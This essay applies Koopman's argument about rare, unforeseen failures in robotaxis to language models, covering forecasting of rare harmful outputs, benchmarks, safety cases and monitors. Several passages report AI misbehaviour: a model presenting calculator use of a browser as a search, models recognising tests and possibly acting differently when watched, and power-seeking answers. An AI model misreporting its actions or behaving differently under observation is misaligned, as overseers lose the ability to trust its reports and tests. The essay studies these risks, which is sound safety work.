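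The second November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November. This was a corner case because it combined two ordinary conditions, an officer in the road and a blocked view. It comes closer than the other recalls to the rare surprises that worry Koopman, although one collision isn't enough to tell how rare the combination is.

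Flooding is rarer than roadworks in most cities, but any engineer could foresee it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. Because the cars had detected the danger, the weakness was in h, not d, in the formula above.

The clearest correlated surprise came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Slotkin (2026) recounts in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that Waymo's cars treated the dark traffic signals as four-way stops, as programmed, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. Requests came in faster than staff could answer, and hundreds of cars stalled. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, and Slotkin adds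 that nobody was hurt.

The cars could handle a single dead traffic signal, a familiar problem, but they had trouble when so many signals failed at once. Koopman told Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, that human drivers each react differently to an emergency, whereas "computer drivers all react the same way". Even if 98% of vehicles respond correctly, a fleet of 1,000 has 20 cars in trouble at the same time. He proposed a full rehearsal in San Francisco, modelled on the emergency exercise that American airports must hold every three years.

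### A low crash rate and a heavy tail

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence on the other side. By July 2026 its cars had driven more than 220 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 93% fewer pedestrian injuries than human drivers on the same roads. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, takes these figures from the company but notes that peer-reviewed analyses reached similar conclusions. He argues that people demand perfection from machines while accepting about 115 deaths a day in crashes involving human drivers, and that delaying driverless cars therefore also leads to deaths.

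Koopman disputes such comparisons on several grounds. The software kept changing, so the miles were not all driven by the same system. Remote staff contribute to a safety record that the public credits to the computer. An empty robotaxi has no passengers to injure, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving safer. Some human benchmarks date from the pandemic, when driving was unusual. A robotaxi that stops or brakes without reason can also shift risk onto other road users.

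These objections could shrink the advantage, but they would have to be very large to reverse it. If the true human rate were half of the benchmark, Waymo's cars would still have had 88% fewer serious crashes. The objections matter more for deaths, which are much rarer. The July total was still below the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated as a minimum. Past miles are also weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in a new city with different conditions.

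A low crash rate is still compatible with a heavy tail. Suppose robotaxis had six serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. People often crash because they are distracted, speeding or drunk. A computer that avoids these failings can be far safer overall, even if each of its six crashes came from a different rare surprise. The company would then run into Koopman's ceiling when it tried to get from six crashes to one.

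Most surprises also do no harm, as with the eleven closed-lane entries, so they don't show up in a crash rate. An average over past driving leaves out disasters that have not happened yet, such as a major earthquake in a city full of robotaxis. Koopman and Widen add that an average can hide who bears the risk. They imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, which many people would reject.

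So the record is evidence that learning-based cars can become safer than human drivers on average. It is weaker evidence about what drive/fail/fix can achieve alone, because Waymo's cars also had human help.

### Remote assistants

A remote assistant is a person who helps a driverless vehicle from a distance when its software cannot determine what to do. In his 2026 essay, Koopman argues that the industry has in effect "already admitted defeat" on catching every edge case and now relies on these people to supply common sense. He thinks robotaxis currently need them to be viable outside tightly limited conditions. He lists four things that must go right.

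The car must detect that it needs help (the fraction d again), which is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. Then the assistant must understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A live view may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was struck by the car, or that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

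The assistant also needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene may take tens of seconds, and a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 290 metres in ten seconds. On a freeway, the car therefore usually has to reach safety by itself first. Company policy may also forbid assistants to move a vehicle remotely. Assistants also make mistakes that the car cannot correct. If a car can't tell whether a light is red and the assistant wrongly says it is green, the car will probably run the red light. Koopman therefore wants companies to train, qualify and monitor assistants as safety-critical workers.

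He also attributes every robotaxi incident in the news to a failure of one of these four conditions, which seems too broad. The school-bus fault fits only in that the cars did not request help, but a car that has recognised a stopped school bus should not need any.

Companies must also be able to afford enough assistants. If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help an hour, about 17 assistants are busy on average. If each car needs help every five minutes during a blackout, and each answer takes two minutes, the company needs 400 assistants. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes their fleets have not yet been through.

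## Rare failures in general-purpose AI

Language models, and the agents that run on them, also learn from examples, and their developers also find and fix failures. Koopman's argument might therefore apply to them, but no published work appears to cite his 2018 paper to make that case. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) comes closest. It covers systems from self-driving cars to artificial general intelligence, but it cites Koopman in a passage on how cars perceive the road, for the claim that difficult cases do not "thin out" as engineers consider more of them. Koopman himself writes about physical machines. His book, which he previews in the Embedded Online Conference's *Embodied AI Safety*, covers robotaxis, medical devices and household robots.

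Others reached a similar conclusion independently. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) had already listed rare, long-tailed events as an open problem for machine learning in general. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* is closer to Koopman's arithmetic. Its author imagines a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new problem, and counts 100^6, or a trillion, possible problems. But this counts the same six subsystems again for each order they can be listed in. The correct figure is about 1.2 billion, still far too many to fix one at a time. One commenter objected that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. In the same discussion, the author extends the argument to artificial general intelligence and expects corner cases to account for most of its risk and most of its value.

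### A billion queries a day

If one query in 100 million triggers a certain failure, a developer who tries a million representative queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it. At a billion queries a day, the failure would occur about ten times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies query volume by the failure probability found in testing to get the expected number of incidents. That number depends on whether "failure" means only harmful output or also includes missing refusals and gibberish.

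A model with 1,000 such kinds of failure would fail on one query in 100,000. The million test queries would reveal about ten kinds, and fixing those ten would lower the failure rate by 1%, as in Koopman's harder case. But the first day of public use would reveal nearly all 1,000 kinds, because each would occur about ten times. Koopman's cars, by contrast, would have to drive 100 billion miles to meet each kind once on average.

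This speed is useful only if somebody notices the failures, and 10,000 of them would occur on that first day. They can be harder to notice than a car swerving, because a user who asks for weapon instructions and gets them has no reason to report the failure.

OpenAI tries to find failures before release by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write another. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the study covered about 1.3 million conversations and that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000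 messages. OpenAI also warns that a million-sample run would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, and the failure in the example above is ten times rarer than that.

A new model can also fail in a new way. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. In a retrospective check, Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. For the later GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce. Because calculator hacking was fairly common, catching it is weak evidence that the audit would catch rare failures.

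### How a language model differs from a car

Few people try to confuse a robotaxi, but many try to make a language model misbehave. If one of them publishes a wording that works, a one-in-100-million query may quickly become common. This strengthens Koopman's argument, because tests on ordinary queries will underestimate the danger. However, developers can also search for failures deliberately, which weakens the premise that they must wait to encounter each one by chance. These searches can still turn up failures too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

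The argument is also stronger for general-purpose AI because its uses are open-ended. A robotaxi company can restrict its cars to certain streets and weather, but a general-purpose model has no comparable boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a hazard analysis would have to consider every function people might ask of the model, in every setting. New uses keep adding new kinds of failure, which turns diminishing returns into a true ceiling. A developer can restore some of the boundary by narrowing the product. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a medical adviser should be unable to ask its underlying language model how to make chemical weapons.

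Koopman's argument is strongest when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. More testing will not reveal a failure that never occurs under test, so that failure continues to contribute its full share to the residual failure rate. Models can often recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge records of its own work, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Realistic test material therefore removes most of the clues. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily change its behaviour, but a developer who relies on obvious tests cannot rule out that it does.

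Retraining weakens the argument, possibly by a lot. If one round of training teaches a model to refuse a type of request in any wording or language, it removes thousands of kinds of failure at once. The earlier calculation for cars showed that fixes this broad can turn the hopeless case into the easy one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) credits advances in alignment with greatly reducing the likelihood of harmful outputs.

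A commenter on the forum post extends this reasoning to an AI that sets out to cause a catastrophe. Such an AI would have to generalise very well, since it would have no past catastrophe to learn from, so it should also cope with rare situations. But the commenter and the post's author agree that a system's abilities might generalise well while its goals generalise badly. Broad retraining is therefore a better remedy for mistakes made from ignorance than for misdirected goals.

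### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Language models often show signs of a rare failure before it happens, and this is the best evidence against extending Koopman's argument to them. His two cases assume that a kind of failure leaves no trace beforehand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, 2025) estimates the chance that a query produces a harmful answer, which it calls the query's elicitation probability. The researchers put the same query to a model many times, or read off the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. A query that looks safe after one answer may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger deployment.

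The prediction relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Under the theory, the upper tail of these scores can have one of three shapes, and the researchers give reasons to expect the one called Gumbel. With a Gumbel tail, the score that only one query in n exceeds rises linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

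Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and along the fitted line it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, reaching about 1.8 at one query in 100,000. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000 test queries.

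Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were that close, and 34% of all these forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and similar answers under its worst system prompt. The average error was five percentage points, though they tested this only on multiple-choice questions.

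Going from a million test queries to a billion is a thousandfold extrapolation. That is the largest the researchers tried, and they tried it at much smaller volumes. They assume that queries after release resemble those in the test, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The method could also miss a failure with an abrupt trigger, such as one exact phrase, if similar phrases did not raise the probability of failure at all.

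The main limitation of these forecasts is that someone has to define a behaviour before measuring its probability. The forecasts work when the kind of failure is known but its triggers are not, which covers much of what developers of language models worry about. They cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has imagined, and most of Koopman's surprises are of this kind.

More recent methods need fewer samples but have the same limitation. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and correct the result by importance sampling, as Feng and colleagues did for crashes. For a given query, they can estimate a harmful-output probability of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than brute force needs.

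Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach a rare behaviour in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those that come closest to producing the behaviour, vary them to get a new set, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, four stages reach a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they tested those two models only for excessively long answers, and they caution that their artificial prompts do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

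Developers also need to know how far to trust such estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes agents so that their tail risk is easier to forecast.

### Benchmarks for known failures

Most safety benchmarks test for failures that somebody has already described. In January 2026, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classified 170 as tests for "known knowns", such as bias or responses to a fixed list of attacks. Another 33 looked for new examples of risks that researchers only partly understood. Five covered problems that are well documented in other machine-learning research but seldom included in safety tests, such as poor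 performance on data unlike the training data. Only two addressed "unknown unknowns", or entirely unforeseen behaviour.

Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions and nobody can write a question about a failure they haven't imagined. More open-ended methods can do better. The review mentions evaluations in which language models write the test questions, and simulations in which interacting models begin to follow one another.

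Developers could at least state what their tests leave out, but they do so for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks. 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which count a rude answer the same as a catastrophic one.

### A safety case for failures not yet seen

Suppose a model answers a million representative queries without a serious failure. With no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives an even chance that it will answer the next million without one, and a model that handles a billion queries a day answers a million in about 86 seconds.

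Aircraft engineers face the same difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that these engineers study a system's design until they are, for instance, 95% confident that it contains no faults. A failure-free test then supports a prediction covering about ten times the length of the test, and each failure-free period in service extends how far ahead they can predict. For the language model, the first prediction would cover about 14 minutes. Even that is too generous, because nobody understands the inner workings of a large neural network well enough to justify the 95%. The small but non-zero elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues measured also suggest that faults are present.

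A safety case for a general-purpose model would therefore have to show that failures nobody has seen will do limited harm. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, simpler components that check an AI's behaviour as it runs. An ordinary program can cap an agent's payments or block its access to a live database, whatever caused the agent to misbehave. No simple program can recognise every dangerous answer in free text, so a developer may have to use a second AI model as the guard.

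The passage citing Koopman is about cars, but it also applies to general-purpose AI. If a model fails on one query in 10,000 and its monitor independently misses one failure in 10,000, a failure gets through once in 100 million queries. But some cases are hard for every system, so the two will tend to fail together. If the monitor instead misses a tenth of the model's failures, one gets through every 100,000 queries, a thousand times more often. A safety case that relies on a monitor therefore needs evidence of how the monitor performs on the queries the model fails on.

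Where some failures are acceptable, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend resilience, the ability to recover from failures and adapt. Resilience does not suit cases where the harm is irreversible. They suggest that an existential risk might require a failure rate of around 10^(−12), and they criticise people who speak of such risks while relying on tests and red teams (groups who try to make a system fail).

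The case should also state the conditions that would prove it wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each defeater with the remaining risk, the monitoring in place and the events that should trigger a review. Its examples come from physical systems such as drones, where a claim of safe flight might hold "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs". A card for a language model could record the defeater "unless the model behaves differently when it recognises a test" and list access to a new tool as a trigger for review.

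AI companies had done little of this by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published plans of 12 companies, including their assurance processes against loss of control. Ten scored 10% or less for stating the assumptions those processes depend on, and none gave evidence that its processes met its own thresholds.
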